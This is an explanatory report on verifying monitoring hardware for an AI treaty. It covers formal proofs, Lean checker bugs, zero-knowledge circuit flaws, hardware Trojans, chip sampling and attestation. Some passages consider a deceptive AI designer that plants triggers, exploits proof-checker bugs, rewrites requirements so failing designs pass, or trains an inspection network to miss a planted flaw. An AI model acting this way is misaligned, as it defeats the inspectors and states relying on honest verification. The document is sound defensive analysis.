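Suppose the design consists of a hashing circuit and a small working memory that the circuit clears after each block. The proof can use induction to show that after n blocks the box has sent the right n hashes and its memory is clear. The first step is to show that this is true before any blocks are processed, and the second is to show that if it is true after n blocks, it is also true after n + 1.

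1. Before any block arrives, the box has sent nothing and its memory is clear, so the claim holds for n = 0.
2. Suppose the claim holds after n blocks. Whatever block comes next, a box with a clear memory sends that block's hash and clears its memory again. So the claim also holds after n + 1 blocks.

These two steps cover sequences of any length. The second step takes nearly all the work, because the proof has to follow an arbitrary block through the thousands of logic gates that compute H.

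Suppose a dishonest designer adds a trigger that makes the box send out raw traffic whenever a block begins with a secret string. Step 2 is then false for those blocks, so no chain of valid steps leads to it. The proof also fails for a box that behaves well for a billion blocks and then starts leaking, because that box has to keep a count, so its memory is not clear after each block.

The checker applies the same rules to every proof, so nobody needs to read the proof, even if a hostile AI wrote it. People do have to read the specification and trust the checker, which can be far smaller than the proofs it examines. In Lean, the checker is a small program called the kernel. Lean (2026) lists several independent versions of it, and anyone can write another.

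### A leak that the specification misses

Like the plain-English version, this specification doesn't mention timing, so a box that meets it could still leak data through delays. For example, the box could normally send each hash ten clock ticks after the block ends, but wait eleven whenever the next bit of stolen data is a 1. If the cable carries 100 gigabits per second in 1,500-byte blocks, the box sends about eight million hashes per second. At that rate, the delays could leak about a megabyte per second, or a terabyte in 11 days.

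Engineers can add a clause requiring each hash to leave exactly ten ticks after its block ends, and the dishonest design will fail. But a real box could still leak information by shifting a pulse of light by a fraction of a tick or varying its brightness. The mathematical model of the circuit represents neither, so no proof within the model can rule out these leaks, and Cankaya relies on physical remedies instead.

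Bhargavan's *High Assurance Post Quantum Cryptography* describes KyberSlash, a timing flaw in several implementations of Kyber, an encryption method designed to withstand quantum computers. The time a division took depended on secret numbers, so an attacker could learn about the secrets by timing the program. Bhargavan's team noticed the flaw while proving its own version correct. That version's source code must pass checks that it never branches on secret values or uses them to look things up in memory. Bhargavan points out that these checks don't prevent leaks introduced by the compiler when it translates the program or by the inner workings of the processor.

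Assumptions can also leave a gap. The statement "if 0 = 1, the box leaks nothing" is easy to prove but useless, because its assumption is never true. A realistic specification might assume that traffic always arrives in complete blocks, and the proof would then not cover an attacker who cuts a block short. Engineers can guard against impossible assumptions by requiring an example in which they all hold. They also have to check whether the rest of the system makes the assumptions true.

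Hasan, Hasan and colleagues (2026), in *AI-Assisted Hardware Security Verification*, used AI to write tests for part of an AI chip design that Nvidia has made public, the module that receives configuration commands. The module accepted all 31 commands in the tests without checking whether the sender had permission, and test equipment detected 30 of them arriving at other parts of the chip. The missing check is harmless if something upstream blocks unauthorised senders, but dangerous if every team assumes that another team's module does so.

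### What AI systems have proved

In 2025, Galois' *Claude Can (Sometimes) Prove It* reported that Anthropic's Claude could complete many difficult proof steps but needed an expert to act as its "project manager". Progress since then has been very fast.

Anthropic's *Formalizing Fermat's Last Theorem* describes the first complete computer-checked proof of that theorem, which says that no positive whole numbers satisfy aⁿ + bⁿ = cⁿ when n is greater than 2. Andrew Wiles presented a proof in 1993, but a reviewer found a gap that took Wiles over a year to repair. Dozens of Claude agents translated a simplified version of the repaired proof into the proof-checking language Lean in 11 days, with only occasional high-level instructions from one researcher. The Lean proof has 13 million lines and uses 29,500 intermediate theorems. Anthropic reports no errors in the published argument. Early attempts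 failed because the agents lost track of the project, but the agents succeeded once they had a shared map of which theorems to prove next.

The classification of finite simple groups is a complete list of the building blocks of finite symmetry. About 100 mathematicians wrote the original proof, which fills about 15,000 pages. According to Axiom's *Formalizing the Enormous Theorem* (2026), the company's staff directed dozens of AI agents that produced a Lean proof of 43.1 million lines in 24 days. Most of the mistakes found in the published arguments were minor, such as typing errors and missing conditions, but 34 needed substantial attention. The worst concerned the Unbalanced Group Theorem. Cook (2026) reports in *The Unbalanced Group Theorem* that the theorem is true but its published proof was wrong. Cureton, Ilin and colleagues proved it in a different way in *The Classification of Finite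 Simple Groups, formalized in Lean*.

At 50 lines to a page, Axiom's proof would fill about 860,000 pages. Somebody has to run the checker on it, though nobody has to read it. Xena's *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026), a blog post by the mathematician Kevin Buzzard, describes his attempt to run the checker on the Fermat proof. His own computer ran out of memory, so Anthropic gave him access to one with 96 processor cores and 500 gigabytes of memory. A government checking a rival's design would want to use its own machine, which it could easily afford.

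Both proofs followed an existing human proof, which a new device would not have, although the mathematics is usually much easier. Proofs about software are closer to what a treaty needs, but they used to be extremely labour-intensive. The correctness proof for seL4, the core of an operating system, took about 11 person-years for 10,000 lines of code. Ammann writes in *Safeguarded AI*, the plan of a research programme at the British agency ARIA, that seL4 then withstood sustained attacks by testers on real systems, including a manned helicopter.

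At that rate, 1,200 lines would take an expert more than a year. Galois' *High Voltage* describes an attempt to use AI to prove that much code correct in days or weeks. The code is the part of Linux that sets up connections for WireGuard, a widely used system for encrypted communication. The research organisation RAND is paying two companies to try this, Galois using an older proof language and Math, Inc. using Lean. They agreed to deliver either a proof that the code follows its protocol and never misuses memory, or an account of where the tools fell short. In late August 2026 the project's page reported neither result, so the project isn't yet evidence for or against the method.

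*Who Watches the Watchers* examines lean-zip, a file-compression program that ten AI agents wrote and proved correct by themselves. Testing found no errors in the proved code, but it did find two bugs outside what the proofs covered. One allowed an attacker to disable the program, which no specification ruled out. The other was a memory error in the software that runs Lean programs, and the proofs relied on that software being correct.

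Proofs about existing software also depend on a translation. Runtime Verification's *Verifying Linux's Rust Code* describes tools that convert parts of Linux into Lean, where AI systems prove properties of the code. Engineers rewrite by hand whatever the tools can't convert, and add automatic checks that tie the rewritten part to the original. Lean's kernel checks every proof, but if the translation were wrong, a valid proof would be about a different program from the original.

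### What AI can do in chip design

Engineers describe a circuit in text called register-transfer level (RTL) code, which software turns into gates and wires. *FormalRTL* (Li, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) uses an ordinary C program as the specification. AI agents divide the program into parts and write a circuit for each. A separate tool then tries to prove that the circuit and the program always give the same result. If they differ, the tool produces an input that shows the difference, and the agents use it to fix the circuit.

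Li and colleagues tried this on circuits for adding, multiplying, comparing and rounding numbers, the longest about 1,130 lines. They ran the process 20 times, giving the agents 20 chances to fix each part. First attempts succeeded in 5% to 95% of runs, depending on the part, and the range rose to 70% to 100% after repairs. A whole design succeeds less often because every part has to work. The longest circuit contains two parts with success rates of 85% and 95%, so a complete run would succeed at most about 81% of the time. The paper details two comparisons with engineers' circuits, in which the AI's circuits were 21% and 37% larger and took 42% and 85% longer to produce a result.

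Tran (2026), in *Open-Source LLM-Driven Formal Verification*, got much worse results from a system built on free tools and GPT-4o, an OpenAI model from 2024. Tran planted one bug in each of six small circuits and gave the system several attempts at each. It reliably repaired only a simple arithmetic unit, by changing a single character. The failures had different causes:

| Circuit | What went wrong |
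|---|---|
| Counter | The repair was correct, but a test for whether the circuit could reach its highest count stopped too early |
| Arbiter, which shares a resource between users | The description called for taking turns, which needs memory, but the circuit was declared to have none |
| Serial transmitter and data queue | The model couldn't fix behaviour that unfolds over many clock ticks |
| Bus interface | Fixing one property tended to break another |

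Newer models would probably do better in both experiments, since FormalRTL also used models well behind the current best, GPT-4.1 and GPT-5. But the fingerprinting box would need memory and exact timing, and both systems struggled with those. Li and colleagues' 70% came from an adder that had to work over several ticks, while the version without that requirement reached 100%.

A low success rate slows the work but isn't dangerous in itself, because when the agents fail, the tool rejects the circuit and the engineers have nothing to install. It is dangerous for a tool to pass a bad circuit, and Tran found a tool that did. Engineers can keep the properties they want to prove in a separate file and attach it to the circuit. The free tool discarded that file without warning and reported success, whatever the circuit did. When Tran put the same properties inside a faulty circuit that had passed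 this way, the tool found the fault.

A "pass" can also mean less than it seems to. Some tools search for violations only within a fixed number of clock ticks. That is enough for an adder that always finishes in five, but it would miss a box that starts leaking after a billion blocks. Ruling out such a leak takes a proof by induction. Tests establish even less. In *AgentDV*, Goli, Liu and colleagues (2026) had Claude write tests for a range of circuits, including security components from OpenTitan, an open-source chip project. Each set took about 150 seconds and cost about 11 cents, but on average the tests exercised only 74.5% of the lines of code, so a designer could hide a trigger in the rest.

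### Who writes the specification

Even when proofs are easy to produce, people must still decide what to prove. In Ammann's words, "the trust base concentrates into the specs and surrounding assumptions". ARIA's original plan of 2024 was to show that AI could work in safety-critical fields under mathematical guarantees, and to build agreement that powerful AI should operate only behind "gatekeepers" that enforce such guarantees. In May 2026, ARIA dropped the second aim because timely international agreement on gatekeepers had become less likely. AI had also improved faster than ARIA expected, so the agency moved £18 million from training AI models to tools for producing and checking proofs. Some of these tools are meant to help people find hidden assumptions and overlooked cases in a specification.

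It is easy to make a mistake even in a one-line formal statement. Buzzard gives a version of Fermat's Last Theorem that refers to "natural numbers" instead of positive ones. Lean counts zero as a natural number, and 0³ + 0³ = 0³, so the statement is false. In October 2026 OpenAI released 722 mathematics papers, and Buzzard looked at the 290 theorems that came with Lean code. For about 38 of them, the code doesn't state the paper's main theorem, although OpenAI never said that it did. For the classification of finite simple groups, the statement alone depends on about 5,600 lines of definitions. Buzzard has not met anyone who claims to have carefully checked the definitions of the rarest groups. He thinks the best evidence by far that they are correct is that Axiom managed to prove the theorem.

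A successful proof is good evidence that the definitions it relies on are correct in mathematics, but poor evidence that a specification is correct in security. If the definition of a group were wrong, the classification of finite simple groups would probably be false, so no proof of it would exist. A security specification with a missing clause is easier to satisfy than the full one, so a successful proof does not reveal the omission.

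Zheng, Imperial and colleagues (2026) similarly conclude in *A Survey on LLM-Integrated Hardware Design Verification* that AI-written tests, repairs and proofs for chips can pass every available tool's checks without capturing what the engineers intended. The risk grows if the AI doing the design can edit the requirements. Instead of fixing a failing circuit, it may add an assumption that rules out the failure. Wang (2026), in *Between Spark and Silicon*, would therefore leave accepting a design and changing the criteria to people or systems that the designing AI can't influence.

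States could also each write a specification without seeing the other's, and the AI would have to prove that its design satisfies both. If only one state remembered to include a clause about timing, that clause would still protect both. The extra proof would require little human effort, since the AI does the work, but it would not rule out a leak that neither state had thought of.

### A missing equation

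Some treaty proposals would use zero-knowledge proofs to show what a model computed, but omissions in such systems have already let false proofs pass. Programmers first turn the computation into a set of equations, called a circuit although it involves no hardware. The inspected party fills in secret numbers and proves that they satisfy every equation. If the programmers leave out an equation, the inspected party can fill in false numbers and still pass.

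Suppose x is the difference between the answer that a company gave and the answer its approved model produces. The circuit should report r = 1 if x is zero and r = 0 otherwise. A standard way to do this uses a helper number h, which the company supplies, and two equations:

r = 1 − x × h

x × r = 0

If x is 5, the second equation forces r to be 0, and an honest company satisfies the first by choosing h = 1/5. Without the second equation, a dishonest company can choose h = 0, which gives r = 1, and appear to prove that a false answer came from the approved model. Tests with honest software would never reveal the problem, because honest software always chooses h = 1/5.

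Something very similar happened to Tornado Cash, a service that hid the origin of payments on the Ethereum blockchain. In October 2019 its developers disclosed a flaw in a hash function they had taken from a shared library. One line used a symbol that filled in the result without creating an equation to enforce it, so anyone could claim whatever hash they liked and withdraw money they had never deposited. The developers used the flaw to move the customers' money to safety, then replaced the circuit.

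To rule out such flaws, a formal proof has to show that no false claim can satisfy the equations, whatever numbers the inspected party supplies. It also has to cover the equations the software actually uses. FlashProve's Lean proof covers the protocol, so a missing equation in the program could still go undetected.

### When the checker is wrong

Proof checkers can themselves have bugs. In the summer of 2026, people and AI systems found several in Lean that would have let a dishonest author prove any statement. The first complete exploit of one of them was an apparent disproof of the Collatz conjecture, a famous open problem about whole numbers. In *Postmortem for Lean kernel soundness bug #14576*, skybrian quotes the Lean developers' account that Ramana Kumar published this AI-assisted "disproof" on July 25, and that it worked only because of a bug in the kernel.

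The obvious defence is to run a second checker written by other people. Nanoda, written in a different programming language, and lean4lean, written in Lean itself, are both independent checkers. The Lean release notes for July 22, July 28 and August 21 (Lean, 2026) show how well this defence would have worked.

| Fixed in 2026 | Bug | Would other checks have caught a false proof? |
|---|---|---|
| July 22 | A malicious program running alongside the kernel could trick it | Yes, the recommended procedure for suspicious proofs was safe |
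| July 28 | The kernel didn't fully check one unusual kind of definition | Not always: nanoda lacked this bug but had another, and one proof could exploit both |
| August 21 | A faulty test let the kernel misuse certain proofs | Not by nanoda, which accepted the false proof too, but the developers believe that lean4lean doesn't have this bug |
| August 21 | Some answers depended on the order of earlier questions | Yes, nanoda rejected both known exploits |
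| August 21 | A counter in memory could overflow on machines with at least 18 gigabytes free | Yes, nanoda was unaffected |

Nobody is likely to stumble on such a bug while writing an honest proof, but a deceptive designer would search for one. AI is good at finding these bugs. Hulin found the first bug in the table with the help of GPT-5.6 Sol, and OpenAI's internal models found the one about the order of questions. An OpenAI agent then wrote two exploits for it. The developers fixed Kumar's bug within an hour of the formal report. But a treaty device might stay in use for years, so states would have to recheck its proof whenever someone finds a bug in the checker.

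A larger trusted computing base adds further risks. *A “proof” of Fermat’s Last Theorem that fits the margin* (2026), by the security company Trail of Bits, presents an invalid proof a few lines long. Lean can save time by running compiled code instead of reasoning step by step, but then the compiler must be trusted as well as the kernel. The proof uses a case where the two give different results, which is taking the part of a text that starts at an extremely distant position. Lean's definition gave an empty text, while the compiled code gave the whole text. Combining these results "proved" that an empty text equals a non-empty one, and any statement follows from a contradiction. Lean can list the assumptions behind each proof, and the list for this one included the compiler.

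States could refuse every proof that relies on compiled code. They could also ban unusual definitions like the one behind Kumar's exploit, since a proof about a small circuit needs little beyond bits and finite lists. Each state could write a private checker so that the AI couldn't practise on it. A more ambitious approach is to prove the checker correct. *Lean4Lean* (2024) does this for parts of Lean's kernel, and the work uncovered a bug that the developers fixed.

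### Review by rivals

If states publish the design, the specification and the proof, each state's own engineers and AI systems can look for flaws. Each state has a strong reason to look hard, because it would rely on the device to detect the other's violations. The discoveries in Lean show that AI reviewers can find mistakes in software that experts have examined with unusual care.

A reported flaw is easy to confirm, but a review that turns up no flaws is hard to interpret. Wang warns that different AI systems may have learned from the same data, share a mistaken specification or rely on the same faulty tool. Their agreement then adds much less confidence than agreement between independent witnesses. Shared mistakes also occur without AI. For example, Lean's kernel and nanoda both accepted the same false proof.

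Shared blind spots can make a review look more thorough than it was. Suppose two AI reviewers each find 20 flaws, including 16 that both find. If they search independently and all flaws are equally easy to find, this overlap suggests that each found about 80% of the flaws, so the total is about 20 ÷ 0.8 = 25. Together they found 24, so about one should remain. But two similar models would also overlap heavily if both found the easy flaws and missed the hard ones, in which case many more could remain.

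Checking a design with different methods helps more than checking it with additional models of the same kind. One state could attempt its own formal proof while another attacks a working prototype and a third party tries to write a specification from scratch. The organisers could also plant hard-to-find flaws in copies of the design and see which reviewers find them, though they can plant only the kinds of flaw they have thought of.

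Unlike ordinary reviewers, a rival state that finds a way to cheat the device has an incentive to keep it secret for later use. Silence is risky because the other state may have found the same flaw, in which case neither can rely on the device. But a state that cares more about cheating than about catching its rival may accept that risk. Reviewers from countries outside the rivalry would have less reason to stay silent, particularly if the agreement paid a large reward for every flaw they demonstrated.

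## Whether a manufactured chip can be shown to match its design

A formal proof applies to a mathematical description of a circuit, but inspectors have to rely on the manufactured chip. If someone alters the chip during production, the proof is still valid for the design but no longer applies to the chip. A malicious change of this kind is called a hardware Trojan, and a software update can't remove it.

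### From code to silicon

Even if engineers have proved that the code describing the fingerprinting box is correct, someone could interfere at any of the later stages. Software turns the code into a netlist, which is a list of logic gates and their connections. More software arranges the gates into a layout, a drawing of every shape on the chip. The factory makes masks, or stencils, from the layout and uses them to print the shapes onto silicon, layer by layer. Other companies may then package and deliver the chip.

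| Stage | Possible change | How inspectors could find it |
|---|---|---|
| Design software | The software adds or changes gates | Compare the netlist and layout with the code |
| Hand-off to the factory | Someone edits the layout file | Compare hashes of the file, unless the culprit works inside the factory |
| Masks | Staff alter the stencils, which affects every chip printed with them | Compare images of a finished chip with the layout |
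| Fabrication | The factory changes the chemistry of the silicon | Examine the lowest layers with special imaging |
| Packaging | Someone adds a component | X-ray the package |
| Delivery | Someone swaps the chip for another | Guard shipments and test random samples |

In *Trusting Embedded Hardware and Software in Treaty Verification Systems*, Brotz recommends that inspectors work through the stages in order and compare each product with the last one they trusted. They must confirm that it does everything the parties agreed and nothing else. Many of the tools for such comparisons didn't exist when he wrote in 2019. Baker and colleagues still list an important one as an open research problem: a tool that determines whether images of a finished chip match its design code.

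The early stages are easier because they involve only files. A program can prove that a netlist behaves like the code, so states don't have to trust the company or AI that supplied the design software. Once manufacturing begins, inspectors need physical evidence.

### Trojans that are hard to see

Transistors work because the factory adds impurities, called dopants, to different regions of the silicon. *Stealthy dopant-level hardware Trojans* (Becker, Regazzoni and colleagues, 2014) describes a Trojan, first presented in 2013, made only by putting the wrong dopants in a few transistors. An altered gate can give the same output whatever its input. The chip has no extra gates or wires, so photographs of its wiring match the layout.

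Becker and colleagues applied the idea to a random number generator modelled on the one in Intel's Ivy Bridge processors. The generator is supposed to produce unpredictable 128-bit numbers. The Trojan leaves only n of those bits unpredictable to the attacker, who chooses n in advance. If n is 32, the attacker can quickly try all 4.3 billion possibilities with a computer. The numbers still passed the generator's built-in test and a standard set of statistical tests for randomness.

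This Trojan is hard to catch by testing because nobody knows in advance what a random number should be. The fingerprinting box is less exposed because each block of traffic has only one correct hash. If an altered gate made the box produce wrong hashes, engineers would notice as soon as they recomputed a few. A Trojan in the box would need a trigger to keep it dormant during testing, and a trigger usually requires more changes for inspectors to find.

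Electron microscopy can reveal dopant changes, though it takes a lot of work. Cankaya is too pessimistic in describing them as nearly impossible to detect even with this method. In the year after the first demonstration, Sugawara, Suzuki and colleagues (2014), in *Reversing Stealthy Dopant-Level Circuits*, took apart a chip that used the same principle and could distinguish all four combinations of dopants under an electron microscope. They had to photograph a layer close to the transistors, which can take up to 16 times as many images as a wiring layer.

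Changes to the layout are easier to find. Ruhr University Bochum's *Detecting manipulations in microchips* describes a test on four chips with different feature sizes. The researchers couldn't alter the finished chips, so they made 40 small changes to the design files, then searched for mismatches without knowing where to look. Their program found 37 and missed three, all on the chip with the smallest features, made with a 28-nanometre process. It also raised about 500 false alarms among more than 1.5 million cells, the small standard circuits that make up a chip.

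Better photographs might have revealed those three changes. But Dorschel, Walendy and colleagues (2026) studied the same images in *Hardware Trojans from Invisible Inversions* and found that some cells with opposite functions look alike. For example, an inverter turns a 1 into a 0 and a buffer leaves it unchanged, yet some inverters and buffers on the 28-nanometre chip show the same pattern of connections. The 40- and 90-nanometre chips also had at least one such pair.

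To show the danger, Dorschel and colleagues swapped two cells in the layout of a small open-source processor. In simulation, the altered processor treated every program as if it had full privileges. They didn't manufacture the altered processor, but they could tell from existing images of the cells involved that inspectors using the same methods would miss the swap.

Engineers can fix this by leaving the confusing cells out of the design, with almost no loss of speed or space. This doesn't protect against a factory that also tampers with dopants, a case outside the scope of the study. The researchers think no practical defence exists against a factory that can change anything.

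### The nuclear precedent

Since the late 1980s, arms control researchers have struggled to build electronics that both sides of a treaty can trust. Before a state dismantles a warhead under a treaty, inspectors want to confirm that the warhead is real. They could measure its radiation, but the measurements would reveal secrets of its design. Researchers therefore proposed the information barrier, a device that measures the radiation, analyses it internally and displays only "pass" or "fail". The inspected state has to be confident that the device leaks nothing else, while the inspectors need assurance that it has no hidden switch that makes it pass a fake.

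American researchers built one such device for the Trilateral Initiative, a project of the United States, Russia and the International Atomic Energy Agency. That device used five computers. Britain and Norway later built a much simpler one around an 8-bit processor and published its software and circuit diagrams. But *Vintage electronics for trusted radiation measurements and verified dismantlement of nuclear weapons* (Kütt and Glaser, 2019) concludes that thirty years of work had not produced a device that satisfied both parties.

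One obstacle is that each party wants to be the last to handle the device before its use. *Simultaneous Authentication and Certification of Arms-Control Measurement Systems* (MacArthur, Hauck and Thron, 2012) suggests solving this by having the parties design the device together and the inspected party examine several identical copies. The inspectors would then choose one copy at random for the measurement and take at least one other home to dismantle.

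Suppose there are ten copies and the inspected party has secretly altered one. If the inspectors take one home to dismantle, they are as likely to take the altered copy as to use it. If they take home all nine that they don't use, the cheating has only a one in ten chance of success, because the altered copy must be the one in use. If two or more copies were altered, the inspectors would be certain to take home at least one altered copy. This procedure settles who handles the device last, but it works only if dismantling a copy reveals the alteration. MacArthur and colleagues also warn that it can be cumbersome and expensive, since someone has to guard every copy.

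Kütt and Glaser tried to make an inspection device easier to trust by using very old electronics. It runs on an Apple IIe, a home computer from the early 1980s, whose 6502 processor dates from the 1970s. The 6502 has only 4,237 transistors, and enthusiasts have mapped every one. Kütt and Glaser also argue that nobody in the 1970s would have planted a flaw in the chip to defeat an inspection device that hadn't been invented.

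The device sorts gamma rays into twelve energy ranges and compares the counts with those from a trusted object. In tests with weak laboratory sources, it clearly separated 150 measurements of the right object from 150 of a slightly different one. At the radiation levels expected in a real inspection, each measurement would take two to three minutes. Inspectors would still need evidence that the processor was an original and not a modern copy with something added. Kütt and Glaser suggested X-ray microscopy or proof of the chip's age but had tried neither. The computer also needed two new circuit boards to read the detector, and one of those boards contained a ready-made power supply.

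### Comparing warheads without electronics

In *A zero-knowledge protocol for nuclear warhead verification* (2014), Glaser, Barak and Goldston proposed avoiding complex electronics altogether. Their method uses detectors filled with tiny droplets, some of which turn into visible bubbles when neutrons pass through. It works like this, with round numbers for one detector:

1. The inspected party privately sends a beam of neutrons through a genuine warhead and finds that 400 bubbles form in the detector behind it.
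2. It prepares another detector that already contains 800 bubbles, so that a genuine warhead will bring the total to 1,200.
3. The inspectors watch as the beam passes through the warhead under inspection and into the prepared detector.
4. If the warhead is genuine, every detector ends up with about 1,200 bubbles, which is what the beam would have produced with no warhead there. The inspectors therefore learn nothing about its design.
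5. If a fake lets through enough neutrons to make 600 bubbles, the total is 1,400. Chance alone would typically change the total by only about 35, so the inspectors notice.

A cheater could prepare detectors to suit a fake warhead. To prevent this, the inspectors also test a reference warhead that they believe is real, and they randomly choose which set of detectors to use with each warhead. A cheater who has prepared a different set for each warhead has a 50% chance of getting the wrong pairing in each round. After five rounds, the chance of discovery is 1 − (1/2)⁵, or about 97%.

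In *A physical zero-knowledge object-comparison system for nuclear warhead verification*, Philippe, Goldston and colleagues (2016) tested the method on hidden arrangements of steel and aluminium cubes, not on nuclear materials. A matching arrangement gave the expected flat result. Three of the four altered arrangements stood out clearly. The fourth, with one aluminium cube in place of a steel one, was borderline and would have needed more measurements.

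A review by Sandia, an American nuclear weapons laboratory, found several practical problems with the method. Marleau, Brubaker and colleagues point out in *Zero Knowledge Protocol* that it shows only that objects are identical, so without a trusted reference they could all be empty containers. A failed test also reveals part of what the inspected party put in the detectors, so an honest mistake, such as a slight misalignment or a beam that stops early, could expose secrets. Repeating the test improves confidence, but each measurement might take tens of minutes or hours.

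This method can't replace a network tap, because hashing traffic requires electronics. But both have the advantage that an honest result contains nothing the inspected party needs to hide. An information barrier's task is harder, because it must turn secret measurements into a verdict that the inspectors can't recompute.

### Opening a sample of chips

Electron microscopy destroys the chip, so inspectors can use it only on samples. If 1% of the chips in a large delivery contain a Trojan, inspectors have to open 299 chips for a 95% chance of finding at least one, since 0.99²⁹⁹ is just under 5%. That is about 0.15% of the chips in a data centre with 200,000 AI chips. The table shows how the number changes with the share of altered chips and the reliability of the inspection.

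| Share of chips altered | Chance that opening an altered chip reveals the Trojan | Chips to open for 95% confidence |
|---|---|---|
| 100% | 100% | 1 |
| 10% | 100% | 29 |
| 1% | 100% | 299 |
| 1% | 50% | 598 |
| 0.1% | 100% | 2,995 |

Sampling works best against altered masks, because every chip printed with them has the same flaw. It is much weaker against someone who swaps a few chips during delivery. Inspectors should therefore take samples as late as possible, preferably when the chips arrive at the data centre, and guard the remaining chips from then on.

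A 1% tampering rate may also be far too high for network taps, since one altered tap on the right cable could hide a violation. If a batch of 1,000 taps contains one altered tap, opening 299 gives only a 30% chance of finding it. Inspectors could instead apply the nuclear method to each position by ordering twenty copies, installing one at random and dismantling the other nineteen. A cheat would then have at most a 5% chance of getting an altered tap into that position undetected, if dismantling always reveals the change.

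This may be affordable for taps. Cankaya's high estimate for the main components at a 200,000-chip data centre was $885,000, so twenty sets would cost about $18 million, or 0.2% of what such a data centre costs. That doesn't include the microscopy, which could easily cost more than the taps.

X-rays might eventually let inspectors examine the chips that actually go into service. Paul Scherrer Institute's *New X-ray world record* describes images of the inside of a chip at a resolution of 4 nanometres. Making the images required a synchrotron, a large particle accelerator that produces intense X-rays. Collecting the data for one image took 40 hours, but Fattaruso's *Imaging advance enables 3D maps of the smallest microchips* reports that this could in theory fall to one hour.

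Even then, scanning a whole chip would take far too long. The instrument records about 14,000 points per second, each representing a cube about 4 nanometres wide. One square millimetre of chip, scanned to a depth of a thousandth of a millimetre, contains about 16 trillion of these cubes. That would take 35 years at the present speed or about ten months at the higher one, and a leading AI chip covers roughly 800 square millimetres. Laboratory X-ray machines are more practical than synchrotrons, but *Using a 4-megapixel hybrid photon counting detector* (2026) notes that they are slower and have lower resolution.

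Electrical tests are faster and leave the chip intact. Engineers can, for example, look for unusual power use or radio emissions, according to *Out-of-Band Power Side-Channel Detection for Semiconductor Supply Chain Integrity at Scale* (2026). But Becker and colleagues report that comparing a chip's power use with that of a trusted chip finds a Trojan only if it is at least about a ten-thousandth the size of the whole design. Nvidia's H100 has 80 billion transistors, so a Trojan with almost eight million transistors, enough for nearly 1,900 copies of the 6502 processor, could escape notice.

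### Older circuits and home-made chips

Those figures strongly support making monitoring devices small and simple, but the 6502 is too slow for a tap. It runs at about one million clock ticks per second, so even if it could hash one byte per tick, hashing the traffic on a 100-gigabit-per-second cable would take 12,500 of them.

A purpose-built circuit from an older factory is more realistic. A chip with 25 copies of a hashing circuit, each handling one byte per tick at 500 million ticks per second, could keep up with that cable. At perhaps 20,000 cells per copy, the chip would have half a million cells. If the Bochum program raised false alarms at the same rate as before, engineers would have about 170 places to examine by hand. An AI chip with a billion cells would give them more than 300,000.

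Older processes have larger features, which are easier to photograph, and the Bochum program found every change on the three chips with features of 40 nanometres or more. But an older process alone isn't enough, as the lookalike cells on the 90-nanometre chip show, so the parties would also have to choose the cells carefully and pay for images that reveal dopants.

States could avoid inspecting each other's processors by relying only on their own, as in Cankaya's architecture. This keeps the rival out of the supply chain, but a state still has to trust its own factories and suppliers. Cankaya warns that securing a supply chain well enough for even one country's security agencies takes years and expensive infrastructure. Securing one for AI chips would be especially hard, since most states depend on TSMC for the most advanced ones. A domestic factory also doesn't help if the state's design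 software comes from a deceptive AI and inserts a flaw, because the factory would manufacture the flaw with the rest of the design. The state would have to compare the netlist and layout with the proved code before production.

### Using AI to compare images

AI could help with the slow work of matching photographs to layouts. The Bochum researchers expected machine learning to find the changes their program had missed, but Dorschel and colleagues later found all the changes in the same test without machine learning. Their program locates the bright dots where connections run vertically through the chip, then uses a fixed geometric rule to choose the type of cell that best fits the dots.

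Engineers could check a program like that even if an AI wrote it, because they could read the rule, work through examples and test it on chips with known differences. A neural network that outputs "no differences found" is much harder to check. Engineers could test it by planting changes in the design files, as the Bochum team did, but a deceptive AI could have trained the network to miss one specific pattern and put that pattern in the chip.

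The AI could provide better evidence by reconstructing the netlist from the photographs and recording where it found each gate. An ordinary program could then prove whether the reconstructed circuit behaves like the design. People could check some of the gates against the photographs, but a small random sample would not be enough. Dorschel and colleagues needed only two swapped cells for their Trojan. If an AI misreported two cells out of half a million, people checking 300 at random would have about a 0.1% chance of seeing either.

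Each state could instead run its own reconstruction program on the same photographs and have people check wherever the results differ. Two neural networks with similar training might miss the same change, so at least one of the programs should use a fixed rule that engineers can read. The states would also need to take the photographs themselves or watch each other take them, because even a faultless program will pass an altered chip if it is given photographs of a clean one.

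## Whether chip attestation withstands capable attackers

A chip that matches its design can still run forbidden software, and inspectors can't monitor every machine in person. With attestation, a chip uses a secret key held inside it to sign a statement about its identity, software or location, and inspectors can check the signature remotely. Cloud companies already sell attestation to customers who want to know what a distant machine is running, but under a treaty it would have to work on machines owned by the party suspected of cheating.

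### How attestation works

Digital signatures use a pair of keys. The secret key produces signatures, and the public key lets anyone check them. An attestation takes five steps, and the inspecting party has to trust something different at each one:

1. The maker puts a secret key into the chip, for example by burning it into tiny fuses. Inspectors have to trust that nobody kept a copy and that nobody can read the key out later.
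2. When the machine starts, permanent code in the chip hashes the software before running it. This hash is called the measurement. Inspectors have to trust that code, and trust that the software can't change after the measurement.
3. Inspectors send a challenge, which is a random number they have never used before, so the owner can't send a recording of an old reply. Here they only have to trust their own random number generator.
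4. The chip signs the challenge and the measurement together. Inspectors have to trust the mathematics that makes it infeasible to sign without the key.
5. The chip sends a certificate, in which the maker has signed the chip's public key. Inspectors have to trust the maker to certify only keys inside genuine chips, and to protect its own signing key.

Inspectors then compare the measurement with a list of approved programs. A correct reply proves only that someone with a certified key signed it, so it is evidence about the chip only if the key has never left the chip.

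The last step is especially awkward between rivals. If a state's own companies make its chips, the government can order them to certify a key held in an ordinary computer, which can then report anything. If the rival's companies make the chips, the inspectors may be satisfied, but the owner may fear that the maker has hidden something in the chips.

Commercial attestation usually comes with a trusted execution environment, a sealed-off part of a processor that protects a program and its data from everything else on the machine, including the owner's operating system. Versions include Intel's SGX and TDX, AMD's SEV-SNP, and Nvidia's Confidential Computing for AI chips. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (Ansari, 2026) describes Nvidia's version on the H100. Nvidia fuses keys into the chip, the chip will not start unsigned control software, and a trusted execution environment on the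 server's main processor checks the chip's report. Inspectors who rely on that check therefore depend on both the AI chip and the Intel or AMD processor beside it. Ansari also notes that this protection did not yet cover work shared among several AI chips, whereas a large training run uses thousands.

### Locating a chip by signal delay

Attestation can also limit where a chip could be. A server at a known place, called a landmark, sends a challenge and times the signed reply. Light in an optical fibre covers about 200 kilometres per millisecond, so if the reply arrives after 10 milliseconds, the chip is at most

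(10 ÷ 2) × 200 = 1,000 kilometres away.

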